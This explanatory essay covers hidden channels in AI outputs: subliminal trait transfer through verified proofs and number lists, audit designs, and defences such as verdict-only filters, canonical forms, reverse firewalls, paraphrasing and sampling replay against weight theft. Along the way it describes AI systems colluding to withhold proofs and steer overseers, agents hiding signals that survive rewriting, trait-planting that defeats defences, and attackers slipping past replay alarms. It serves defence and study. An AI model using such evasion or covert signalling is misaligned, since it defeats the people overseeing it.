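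Their colour experiments show why a test needs a control student. The untrained model strongly preferred blue. After 43 training steps on numbers, blue had become less likely for 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours had become more likely. An auditor who compared students only with the untrained model could wrongly conclude that a preference for almost any colour had been transmitted.

### Ten generations

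Developers who train on their own models' accepted outputs tend to do so repeatedly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and started a chain of models from each. The first model in a chain wrote lists of numbers. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on the lists that passed a format filter, and that copy wrote the lists used to train the next copy. They continued for ten generations.

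The original teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. Their students did so in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Most of the loss came in the first step, so testing a single generation is little help in predicting how long the remaining preference will last. These rates may be higher than in a typical chain, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers based on how many of their outputs passed the filter.

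Vo and colleagues then asked the tenth generation the same questions with an empty system prompt, and none of the 180 answers mentioned an owl. But on every question, the students' activations were shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added this shift to an untrained model at sufficient strength, the model mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers under the same prompt. The equivalent shift from a control chain produced no mentions of owls. The students still had the trait, but a test of their answers under that one prompt would have missed it.

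### A test for verified data

These results suggest the following procedure for proofs, and with small changes it works for programs:

1. Choose a base model that can pass the verifier often enough, and confirm that a trait passes between two copies of it through plain lists of numbers. If that fails, a negative result with proofs would mean little.
2. Make two teachers. Tell one to love owls, and give the other an instruction of the same form with no particular favourite. If the trait comes from fine-tuning, fine-tune the control teacher on the same number of neutral examples.
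3. Give both teachers the same theorems to prove, with the same limits on time and attempts, and run the same verifier on their proofs.
4. Keep only the theorems that both teachers proved, with one accepted proof from each. If either proof mentions the trait, drop the pair.
5. Train students on each teacher's proofs, using the same order and settings for both. Include students with the teachers' base model and with a different one, and use both LoRA, at several ranks, and full fine-tuning.
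6. Ask every student questions unrelated to the proofs. Use the system prompt from training, an empty one, and the one that users will get.
7. Repeat from step 3 with new random seeds.

Step 4 ensures that the two training sets are the same size and cover the same theorems, since they could otherwise differ widely. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers to favor owls, changing only the random seed. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent.

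A trait might also influence which theorems a teacher manages to prove, and the paired data would not show that effect. A second version of the test can keep everything the verifier accepts, as the real pipeline would.

If the pipeline uses a model to choose among accepted proofs, the auditor also needs versions of that model with and without the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* includes an experiment of this kind. A model instructed to love owls scored pairs of answers from existing datasets, and students trained on data selected using those scores.

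Each test compares students of the owl-loving teacher with matching students of the control teacher. How to interpret a difference depends on the kind of student.

| Student | What it suggests if only the owl lover's students change |
|---|---|
| Same base model, LoRA | Accepted proofs can transmit the trait, at least in the setting where it passes most easily |
| Same base model, full fine-tuning | The transmission doesn't depend on LoRA |
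| Different base model | The proofs may contain clues in their meaning, such as words that the filter missed |

The last row is a useful but uncertain warning sign. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different kinds of model through natural language. They suggest that transfer between models usually fails because different models represent numbers differently. Nobody knows whether Lean proofs behave more like numbers or English.

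### How many answers, and how many students?

Suppose the control students name the owl 12 percent of the time, as Cloud and colleagues' control did, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 20 percent. The usual standards are 5 percent significance, which means a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of independent answers needed in each group is roughly

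n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two standards. With rates of 0.12 and 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2656 / 0.0064, or about 325. A slightly more exact version gives 329, so the auditor should plan for about 330 answers per group. Detecting a rise to only 16 percent would take almost 1,200 per group.

Training one student of each kind and asking each of them 330 questions reveals very little about the training process, because all of a student's answers come from the same weights and so aren't independent. If a training run happened to give its student an unusually strong preference for owls, all 330 answers would reflect that accident.

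Chance differences between students can be large. Blank and colleagues trained six students to get their figure of 67.7 percent, and the 95 percent interval across students runs from 49.0 to 86.4. Treating 5,000 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 66.4 to 69.0, which is far too narrow.

The auditor therefore needs enough students as well as enough answers. If each student answers enough questions to measure its own rate well, the number of students needed per group is about 15.7 × (s/d)², where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation between students from the same kind of run. If d is 8 percentage points and s is 5, each group needs about six students, or eight after the usual correction for small samples. Blank and colleagues' interval implies an s of about 18, which would require around 80 students per group. A small pilot can show which value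 of s is closer.

When repeating the test, an auditor should also collect new proofs for each pair of students. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation came from the random seed used to generate the teacher's data, and much less from the training seed. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per condition but gave all five the same data, so their intervals leave out what may be the largest source of uncertainty.

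Testing for transmitted traits is practical with small models. Van der Weijden and colleagues ran 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed in about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or roughly half an hour each. Tests using proofs will take more computing time, because proofs are longer than lists of numbers and many attempts at them will fail.

Repeating a question is also less informative than asking a new one. Vo and colleagues asked 20 questions three times each, and in one chain the tenth-generation student mentioned owls in 12 of its 60 answers (20 percent). Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of about 10 to 30 percent. Vo and colleagues resampled whole questions to account for the repetition and got a wider interval of 6.7 to 35 percent.

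### Results that are easy to misread

An apparent transmission may come from words that slipped through the filter. When Vo and colleagues gave two owl-loving teachers larger adapters (the weights that LoRA adds), the trait appeared in 72 to 83 percent of outputs that should have been plain lists of numbers. Their filter removed most of those lists because it allowed only digits and punctuation. A proof checker allows almost any name or comment, so a helper lemma called `wise_owl` would pass. Simple word searches can also flag harmless text. A search for "cat" in Lean files will match `List.concat` and much of category theory, so it helps to choose a trait whose name rarely occurs in the data. Clues can also be indirect. Blank and colleagues had a language model look for the numbers 99, 97 and 116, the character codes for the letters in "cat".

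Counting only the expected answer causes the opposite mistake of missing a real change in the student. In Nief and colleagues' tests, students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, only about half of the answers from Qwen students of animal-loving teachers named a single animal as requested, compared with 99 percent for the controls. An auditor should record every answer and compare the full range of answers between groups. But testing 30 traits separately at 5 percent significance gives a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The auditor has to correct for this, or choose one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

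Some methods look for a transmitted trait without knowing what it is. Egan and colleagues work on this kind of unsupervised discovery.

A negative result applies only to the settings that produced it. Full fine-tuning, a high LoRA rank or an empty system prompt can each make a trait seem to disappear, and a later user might bring it back by changing the prompt. Small samples can also make a negative result look stronger than it is. Vo and colleagues calculate that a student that never mentions an owl in 60 answers to 20 questions might still mention one on as many as 16 percent of similar questions. A good report therefore gives the largest effect the test could have missed and lists the ranks, prompts and models tested.

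Finally, auditors mostly worry about misalignment, and a love of owls is only a stand-in for it. Gisler and colleagues call animal preferences a "tractable test case", and they are harmless and easy to measure. But other traits may pass more readily. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that how well a trait passes depends on how strongly the model represents it, and van der Weijden and colleagues found that preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. Dubiński and colleagues found that abilities and backdoors can pass too. A pipeline that blocks a love of owls might therefore still transmit a more harmful trait.

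The auditor can reduce this gap by repeating the test with a misaligned teacher and asking the students questions that tend to draw out harmful answers. If the test uses programs, the auditor also has to consider how the teacher became misaligned. A teacher trained on insecure code, like Cloud and colleagues' teacher, could write programs that pass all of the verifier's tests and still contain security holes. A student might become misaligned from that insecure code even without hidden patterns. The auditor would have to add a security check to the verifier or run the misalignment test on proofs instead.

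## Removing the sender's choice

A developer can shrink a hidden channel without knowing whether anyone uses it. The sender signals by choosing among valid outputs, so it cannot signal if it no longer makes that choice. Some methods leave the sender almost no choice but discard much of what makes the output useful, while others preserve the output but leave the sender more choice.

### Keeping only the verdict

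The most thorough method is to check the proof, report only whether it passed, and delete the text. Christiano considers this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, using a filter that accepts a proof only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. The AI system can't get a "yes" without a valid proof, but it can get a "no" by withholding one, so each theorem can carry at most one bit, however long its proof is. A batch of a thousand theorems could carry 1,000 bits if the reader sees every verdict, or one bit if the developer reports only whether the whole batch passed.

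People need only the checker's verdict when the proof is about something they already have. Suppose an engineer has written the control software for a pump and wants to know that it never opens two valves at once. An AI system can prove this and a checker can confirm the proof, which can then be deleted unread. But if the AI system also wrote the software, every free choice it made in the code remains after the proof is deleted, and those choices could carry a hidden message.

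Deleting the text also prevents anyone else from repeating the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that dozens of people got the same exported file from the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With only a verdict, they would have had to trust whoever ran the checker. A small group could keep the file private and run several independent checkers on it, but outsiders would still have to trust the group.

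Mathematicians usually want more than confirmation that a theorem is true. Commenters on Christiano's post pointed out that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made great progress on the modularity conjecture, which others fully proved a few years later. Merely knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem was true would not have done that. Less is lost by withholding a proof that nobody can follow. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram discusses a machine-found proof and says it isn't clear that people will ever understand it.

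A verdict is no use as training data either, because a later model can't learn how to prove theorems from a list of the ones an earlier model proved.

### Asking for the shortest proof

Christiano's next idea was to recover the whole proof from verdicts alone. The owner asks for the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short. Each question goes to a new AI system, which must give the filter a proof that fits the question. The filter passes on only "yes" or "no".

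Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the shortest valid ones are 1011 and 1101. The questions go like this:

| Is there a proof that... | Answer | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| has length 1? Length 2? Length 3? | No, three times | It is longer than 3 |
| has length 4? | Yes | Length 4 |
| has length 4 and starts with 0? | No | Starts with 1 |
| has length 4 and starts with 10? | Yes | Starts with 10 |
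| has length 4 and starts with 100? | No | Starts with 101 |
| is 1010? | No | 1011 |

This takes eight questions, or two for each bit of the proof. A proof of ten million bits would take 20 million questions.

Christiano also sketched a much faster version. Finding the shortest proof length among a trillion possibilities takes about 40 questions if each one halves the range. The owner then adds random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs. If there are N valid proofs of the shortest length, k constraints leave about N/2ᵏ of them. About 40 more questions are enough to find how many constraints leave only one or two. The filter can then release a whole proof at once, because the AI system has only one that will pass. This method produces a random proof of the shortest length instead of the alphabetically first one. For a proof a trillion bits long, it takes about 80 questions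 in total.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

The weak point is the answer "no", because the filter can check a proof but can't check that an AI system has failed to find one. Suppose the AI systems in the example prefer 1101 because that proof carries a message. The system that has to find a proof starting with 10 withholds 1011, so the filter reports "no". That one false answer makes the owner conclude that the proof starts with 11, and the remaining questions lead to 1101 instead of 1011.

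Christiano's defence was for the owner to destroy any AI system that fails to produce a proof and free any that succeeds. Christiano assumed that each system wants its own freedom more than anything, so a system that withheld a proof would be sacrificing itself for the benefit of others.

Commenters replied that the AI systems might cooperate anyway. They are all in similar situations, so each may be able to predict what the others will do without communicating. They could all follow the same policy, such as withholding every proof that doesn't contain a particular harmful message. If that message eventually gave each of them part of what it wanted, the policy might be worth the risk of destruction. One commenter compared this with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

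At first, Christiano answered that an owner could avoid this by building systems with suitable goals. An AI system that only wants its reward button pressed before its punishment button has nothing to gain from what happens later. But he came to accept that he couldn't prove such a system would always produce its proof. For example, it might withhold the proof because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real button depended on what it did there. He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and credited the objections to Wei Dai and another commenter.

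Coordination could be much simpler with today's AI systems. A developer would probably put every question to copies of one model, and those copies may well make the same choice without reasoning about each other. Punishing failures wouldn't solve the problem, because honest provers often fail too, and the filter can't distinguish their failures from deliberate ones.

A later essay, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, suggests checking the "no" answers with an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a much more powerful prover. The verifier's messages depend on random numbers that the prover can't see, so the verifier will almost certainly catch a false claim. Computer scientists have shown that this works for any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time.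 Finding the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs is such a problem, because a computer can check the candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory.

The AI system could then not choose which proof to give, but it could still refuse to answer. The essay calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle", because the system could use refusals to steer its owner towards different questions. The owner could reduce the risk by deciding in advance which questions to ask after each answer, or by comparing several AI systems. It is also unclear how much extra work the prover would have to do.

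### How far a canonical form can go

Even a cooperative prover would struggle to find the shortest proof. The obvious method is to check every possible text in order of length, and one commenter put the practical limit at about 2⁷⁰ candidates, which covers texts of 70 bits, or about nine characters. Shortcuts could extend the search, but real proofs are far longer, and Wolfram notes that almost no possible theorems have short proofs. Christiano doubted that a hundred smart people working for a hundred years could find the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis, let alone show that it was the shortest.

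In practice, the owner would get the shortest proof that the AI system had found, or claimed to have found, so the sender would again have some choice over which proof to send. Pruning more than halved the machine-written proof about sphere packing, so a first version can be much longer than necessary even if no one padded it on purpose.

A more realistic canonical form standardises how a proof is written without changing its argument. A formatter, a program that rewrites outputs according to fixed rules, can delete comments, name variables in order of appearance and sort lemmas that don't depend on each other. Rules like these would reduce the example lemma's 19.6 bits of free choice to one bit, for the choice between two routes.

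Merging the different routes to a proof as well would remove too much. Lean's logic treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so a canonical form based on that equality would be the same for every proof of a theorem. It would show only that the theorem has a proof, which the verdict already shows. To keep something worth reading, the developer has to keep some of the argument, and whatever the prover can vary in that argument can carry a message.

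For programs, there is also a limit on what any formatter can do. An ideal formatter would give two programs the same canonical form exactly when they behave the same way. But take any program P and consider these two:

- Program A runs P and, if P ever stops, prints "done".
- Program B runs forever and prints nothing.

If P prints nothing itself, A and B behave the same way exactly when P never stops. So an ideal formatter could tell whether each such program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

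Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a program that lists the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics one by one and stops if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but no proof from those axioms can show that it does. A formatter that relied on ordinary mathematical proof could therefore never establish that this one program is equivalent to Program B.

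Most useful programs are much easier to analyse, and a formatter can remove many choices without being ideal. For example, it could replace every subtraction of −50 with an addition of 50, removing one of the choices Hydan uses to hide data. But the developer has to think of each rule, and the sender can still use any choice that no rule covers.

### Adding randomness that the sender doesn't control

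If a developer can't find a canonical form, someone other than the sender can choose among the valid outputs at random. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a method similar to Christiano's random constraints. The user randomly picks a hash function, which turns any text into a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only valid outputs whose number is 0, so about one in m passes.

The essay is concerned with very rare, dangerous outputs. Suppose a task has a trillion valid outputs, of which a thousand are dangerous. If m is a billion, about a thousand valid outputs remain, and the chance that they include a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

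To stop hidden messages, the user needs a much stricter constraint. A sender that can choose among a thousand remaining outputs can still convey about ten bits, so m has to be close to the total number of valid outputs. If the two numbers are equal, one output remains on average, but there is about a 37 percent chance that none remains. The user might then be tempted to relax the constraint, and the essay warns that an untrustworthy AI system could pretend to find no remaining output until the user does.

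The prover also has to do more work. If m is a million, an honest prover needs about a million different valid outputs to find one that passes. This is manageable when it can get them by renaming variables, but not when each one requires a new proof.

To show what a single remaining choice could do, one commenter imagined an AI system choosing between two respectable databases for a medical research project. It picks the one that people more often leave open to the internet, and the model leaks. The reply was that a random constraint wouldn't leave the system that choice. If two outputs remain, they are arbitrary, and the sender doesn't decide how they differ.

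Instead of asking the sender to meet a random constraint, a second machine can alter the message after the sender has written it. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz developed this idea in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), after Edward Snowden's disclosures had shown that spies tamper with people's hardware and software. A reverse firewall sits between a user's computer and the outside world and changes the messages that pass through it. It has to meet three conditions:

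- If the computer works properly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol.
- The firewall preserves the protocol's security even if someone has tampered with the computer.
- A computer that someone has tampered with can't leak information through the firewall.

ElGamal encryption, a relative of the signature scheme that Simmons used, shows how this can work. As before, take p = 23, ω = 5 and the public key k = 17. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair (ωʳ, m · kʳ), with both parts reduced mod p. If m is 9 and r is 3, the pair is (10, 11). A dishonest sender could choose r to carry a hidden message.

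The firewall picks its own random number s and multiplies the two parts by ωˢ and kˢ. If s is 4, the multipliers are 4 and 8, and the pair becomes (17, 19). The sender would have produced the same pair with r = 7, and it still decrypts to 9. Whatever r the sender chose, r + s is random, so the hidden message is gone.

The firewall used only the public key. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz stress that it is not a trusted party, because it shares no secrets with the user and the protocol must be secure without it. A user can also put several firewalls in a row, and only one has to work correctly. But the firewall must be able to change the random part of a message. It can't do this with the ElGamal signatures in Simmons's example, because only the holder of the secret key can compute a new y to match a new x.

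A similar machine for Lean files could shuffle independent lemmas and rename variables at random, and the proof checker could confirm that the result is still valid. Random orderings and names would block messages hidden there as effectively as standard ones. But the machine can't randomise the argument unless it can find other arguments itself, which would make it a second prover.

### Zero-knowledge proofs without a hidden channel

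A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A prover could use one to show an auditor that it has a valid Lean proof without showing the proof itself. But zero-knowledge proofs need random numbers, and a dishonest prover can hide a message in those numbers.

In 2022, Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, in *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, found a way to close this channel. They had to get around the result by Hopper and others that hidden communication is always possible, and undetectable, in a system with enough randomness. Their solution is to fix the random numbers before there is anything to leak:

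1. In a set-up step, the prover and verifier each publish one message. These messages contain commitments to random numbers, which work like sealed envelopes: nobody can see inside, and the owner can't change the contents.
2. The prover receives the statement and its proof (the proof is called a witness). It sends a message computed from the numbers in its envelope.
3. The verifier opens its own envelope, which contains a challenge for the prover.
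4. The prover answers the challenge. Its answer shows that the statement is true and that it used the numbers it had committed to.
5. An observer who has read all the messages checks that they fit together.

After the set-up, the prover has no random choices left. Abdolmaleki and colleagues test this with a game in which a dishonest sender receives a random bit and tries to pass it to a dishonest receiver. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient strategy succeeds noticeably more than half the time without the observer rejecting the messages. Unlike a reverse firewall, the observer doesn't change the messages.

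The guarantee requires at least one party to be honest during the set-up. This condition holds in the paper's motivating example, where malware infects a government computer after the set-up. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that the goal is impossible if both parties are dishonest from the start, except for problems the verifier could solve without a prover. A language model has its traits before any set-up begins, so a developer shouldn't assume that it is honest and would have to control the set-up for the other party.

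A more serious limit for verified outputs is that the guarantee covers only statements with a single witness, which here means a single valid proof. A prover that knows two proofs of a theorem can use either one, and the observer will accept the resulting messages in both cases. By choosing among k possible proofs, a sender could convey up to log₂ k bits, just as it could by publishing the proof. The developer would therefore need a canonical form for the proof before the zero-knowledge step could help.

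The basic version also needs a new set-up for every proof. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe another version that can renew its own set-up indefinitely, but it relies on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data that is much slower than ordinary computing.

### Admitting only standard messages

Tailor's March 2026 protocol for AI agents combines a canonical form with public randomness. An agent's message has no effect on the shared conversation until a small verifier accepts it, and the verifier rejects anything that isn't in the required form.

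An agent that has to state an action, a priority and a status can put the three fields in six orders. If "notify" is another name for the action "report", the agent can write the same message in 12 ways, and its choice among them can carry about 3.6 bits of hidden information. The verifier puts the fields in a fixed order and allows only one name for each action, which leaves one version. It applies similar rules to numbers, metadata and calls to software tools. It also checks that the message follows on from the accepted history, so nobody can alter an earlier message without breaking the chain.

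The agent can still choose what to say. If two plans both achieve its goal, it could use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. Tailor's remedy is to break such ties with a public random number that the agent can't influence. A cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware then shows that the agent followed the rule.

Tailor proves an upper limit on what a conversation can leak. For each message, it adds the information about the secret that is in the message's content to an allowance for everything the verifier doesn't fully control, such as timing and effects on the outside world:

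leakage ≤ sum over all messages of (information in the content + allowance)

The limit is only as accurate as the allowances, which the operator has to estimate. If agents can signal through timing more efficiently than the operator assumed, actual leakage can exceed the calculated limit.

If M valid messages with different meanings remain and the agents can use them reliably, they can leak at least log₂ M bits per message. For example, an agent with eight acceptable plans can send three bits per message, even if every plan is perfectly formatted. Only a rule for choosing among the plans can reduce this leakage.

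Tailor tested the protocol by training programs called decoders to guess a secret from the accepted messages. A decoder's advantage is its success rate minus the rate it would get by always guessing the most common secret. With two equally common secrets, a decoder that is right 84.5 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.345.

In the strictest tests, the highest advantage was 0.0000. In tests with open Llama and Qwen models, it was 0.024 for summarising and 0.036 for group decisions, but 0.345 for both planning and negotiation, which leave an agent many acceptable things to say.

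Tailor also tested simpler ways of handling messages:

| Treatment of messages | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Logged for a later audit | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrased | 0.241 | 59.7% |
| Sanitised | 0.181 | 74.8% |
| Checked by an overseer | 0.000 | 68.8% |
| Fixed format only | 0.000 | 83.3% |

A fixed format alone also reduced the advantage to zero, and agents completed more tasks with it than with any other treatment in the table. These results support using strict formats, but they don't show that the cryptographic proof adds anything. Tailor argues that the proof ties the system to the conditions of the mathematical limit, which a format check alone doesn't do.

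A measured advantage of zero means only that the decoders in the test failed. Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret list of random bits, and the sender flips each bit of its message whenever the next bit on the list is 1. The receiver can use the list to undo the flips and read every bit, but to anyone without the list the result is random, so even a perfect decoder would have an advantage of zero. Tailor therefore treats a low advantage as "evidence, not as a stand-alone proof".

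Other figures from the tests suggest the same thing. In the strict tests, a separate estimate put the messages' information about the secret at 0.0636 bits instead of zero, although small samples can produce such a figure by chance. Tailor also ran an attack that searched for good signalling strategies. The attack's highest decoder advantage was only 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits, the most that a free choice among six options can carry.

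With a cryptographic proof for every message, the median delay was 27.53 seconds, so proofs for a 100-message conversation would take about 46 minutes. Proving every sixth message reduces this to about eight minutes, and the median delay for the other messages was a third of a millisecond. The verifier still checks the format of every message, but most messages come without proof that the agent followed the tie-breaking rule. Tailor recommends proving every message for work that can wait and proving only some messages in live conversations.

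### Having another model rewrite the output

Rewriting is the easiest method to apply to prose and training data. A second model puts each output into its own words, so a code based on the sender's wording, punctuation or spacing is unlikely to survive.

Anwar and colleagues wrote instructions for such a rewriter. It must assume that any feature of the original text may hide data and replace all of those features, but keep every fact, nuance, expression of doubt and change of tone. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the tone, but this also preserves codes that rely on tone. In their own loan experiment, a gloomy or cheerful tone carried the signal, and a rewriter that followed these instructions would pass it on.

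Dineen and colleagues measured how much rewriting disrupts communication between agents that have already learned to pass on a secret. When a separate copy of the agents' own model rewrote the final messages in ten games, the receiver's success rate fell from 98.8 to 45 percent. They judged that 28 of the 160 rewrites kept the facts of originals that were themselves accurate. The receiver had decoded all 28 originals but only 12 of the rewrites, so even faithful rewriting disrupts a code.

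Rewriting worked less well when it started with the first message. In three new games, the agents learned more slowly than in matching games without rewriting, but by round 60 the receivers were right 75, 87.5 and 87.5 percent of the time. The agents had apparently found signals that survived the rewriting, even though some rewrites changed facts, such as describing available logs as under active review. Three games are too few to show how common this is, but a developer who tests a rewriter only on established codes will probably overestimate how well it works.

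One advantage of rewriting proofs is that the proof checker can confirm the rewriter's work. A second prover could even prove the theorem again without seeing the first proof. The only information passed on from the first proof would then be that it exists, but the work would have to be done twice.

In every case, though, the choice passes to the rewriter. Anwar and colleagues instruct it that the surface form of the text "is entirely yours", so it could hide a message as freely as the original author could. It may also pass on its traits unintentionally. In the experiments by Gisler and colleagues, the students that came to prefer dolphins had learned from paraphrases written by their teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same effect in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. A teacher that preferred tigers paraphrased a standard set of instructions and answers,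 and its student came to prefer tigers too.

A developer who rewrites training data should choose the rewriting model as carefully as they choose the original teacher. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that writes code for training data and passes its bias to its successors. The model could also pass on its bias if it only tidied up code written by an unbiased model.

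The safest choice is probably a rewriter with a different base model from the student's. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers don't observe subliminal learning when teacher and student come from different base models. But an attacker may be able to get around this. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for planting traits in training data that worked whichever models wrote the data and trained on it. The traits survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also inspect the trained model's internals and audit its behaviour.

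## Checking how an output was sampled

An auditor can check how the sender chose an output instead of taking that choice away. A language model's text depends on its weights, its prompt and the random draws that pick each token. Someone who has all three can replay the generation and see whether it produces the same text. The equivalent for Simmons's signatures would be to test whether the signer drew r at random, which the ordinary check doesn't do.

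### A three-token replay

Take the prover that swaps p and q and writes the short proof nine times in ten. One common way to pick each token is to lay the probabilities of all the possible next tokens end to end between 0 and 1, draw a random number in that range, and take the token it lands on. The seed fixes the draws, so the auditor can repeat them:

| Position | Possible tokens and their ranges | Draw | Expected token |
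|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `And.intro` 0–0.90, `have` 0.90–1 | 0.950 | `have` |
| 2 | `first` 0–0.60, `hp` 0.60–0.90, `h` 0.90–1 | 0.599 | `first` |
| 3 | `:` 0–0.80, `:=` 0.80–1 | 0.310 | `:` |

The expected output starts with `have first :`, as in the longer proof. Suppose the server sends `have hp :=` instead. Lean would also accept a proof that starts this way, because the writer may choose any name and omit the type.

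The auditor runs the model over the text that the server sent and determines which token the draw would have picked at each position, given the text before it. If the auditor let the replay run freely instead, the two texts would diverge after the first difference. Checking the server's text takes less computation than generating it did, because the model can process all the positions at once.

In the example, `hp` is a weak sign of tampering because the draw missed its range by only 0.001, and a tiny difference in the calculation could have moved the boundary that far. `:=` is a strong sign because, if the ranges at position 3 are the same after `hp`, the range for `:` would have to shrink from 0.80 to below 0.31 to explain the choice.

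Without the replay, a sender could convey up to 2.8 bits by choosing among seven openings. The replay leaves only two that look honest, `have first :` and `have hp :`, so the sender can still convey one bit, but only because one draw happened to land near a boundary.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer rounds to two decimal places, adding 0.004 to 1 and then adding 0.004 again gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on its hardware and on how many requests it is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, a tiny rounding difference can also change which part the token goes through.

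Rinberg and colleagues studied how an attacker could smuggle a model's weights out in ordinary replies. They found that more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly when the seed is the same. They score each token by the estimated probability that an honest server with that seed would have produced it. For the sampling method in the example, they replace the draw with a narrow bell curve centred on it and measure how much of the curve falls in the token's range. With a standard deviation of 0.01, `first` would score 0.54, `hp` 0.46, and `h` almost zero.

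The serving software they tested, vLLM, samples differently. It adds a random offset, fixed by the seed, to the model's raw score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. If the served token's total is Δ below the winner's, the score, in the form given by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, is

score = ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

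where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the assumed size of the noise. The winner itself scores −0.69. A token that trails it by 3.5σ scores −5, the threshold that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use.

### Slowing the theft of a model's weights

In the attack Rinberg and colleagues consider, someone has taken over a server that runs the model, and an accomplice outside collects the replies. A developer can limit most traffic out of a data centre, but it has to let replies through to users. The defence is to log every prompt, reply and seed, and to replay a random sample on a separate, trusted machine. If one reply in a hundred carries stolen data, a random sample of about 460 replies has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

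The replay classifies each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. A token is safe if its score is above the threshold. Below the threshold, it is suspicious if the model ranked it near the top before adding randomness, and dangerous otherwise. The ranking helps because about 0.1 percent of honestly generated tokens from one model received the worst possible score.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 chat prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens that would pass the check at each position and estimated that the check cut the information an attacker could send through the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, or about 0.09 bits per token. The maximum, about 17 bits per token, assumes that the attacker can use any token in the vocabulary.

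The paper is inconsistent about how often this causes false alarms. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01 percent, its discussion describes the rate only as "minimal", and an appendix uses 0.1 percent to illustrate how to set the threshold. The 0.1 percent applies to a different setting, in which an attacker could send up to one bit per token. The figure for the main result is therefore 0.01 percent per token. At that rate, a 500-token reply would have about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and a million-token proof would contain about 100 false alarms.

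Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the servers send 1,000 GB of text a day. If every byte could carry stolen data, the theft would take about one day. With usable capacity cut to 0.5 percent, or 5 GB a day, it would take about 200 days.

This comparison overstates the check's benefit, because an attacker who used the full capacity would send gibberish that a simple filter could catch. Ordinary answers carry very roughly 0.6 to 1.6 bits of entropy per token. Within that limit, and at four bytes of text per token, an attacker would need about 20 to 50 days without the replay. With the replay, at 0.09 bits per token, the theft would take about a year. The replay would then slow the attacker by a factor of roughly 7 to 18 rather than 200, which is still useful.

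Delay is less of an obstacle when the message is short. At 0.09 bits per token, a 500-token reply can carry 45 bits and a million-token proof about 11 kilobytes. Nobody appears to have measured whether proofs leave as much room for hidden data as chat replies do.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order would remove the slack created by rounding differences. Reported slowdowns range from about 5 to 60 percent, which may be acceptable for a prover that runs in the background. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a change with less overhead, in which the server uses a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose whenever several tokens are plausible.

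### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest policy, an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. For every model, it went off in at least 98 percent of the series of 250 honest replies. This is expected with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, since 250 replies contained about 50,000 to 110,000 tokens.

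The same alarm missed an attacker who didn't know the seed and hid data by choosing among the model's top few tokens. Many of those choices didn't match the draws, but they ranked high enough to count as suspicious rather than dangerous.

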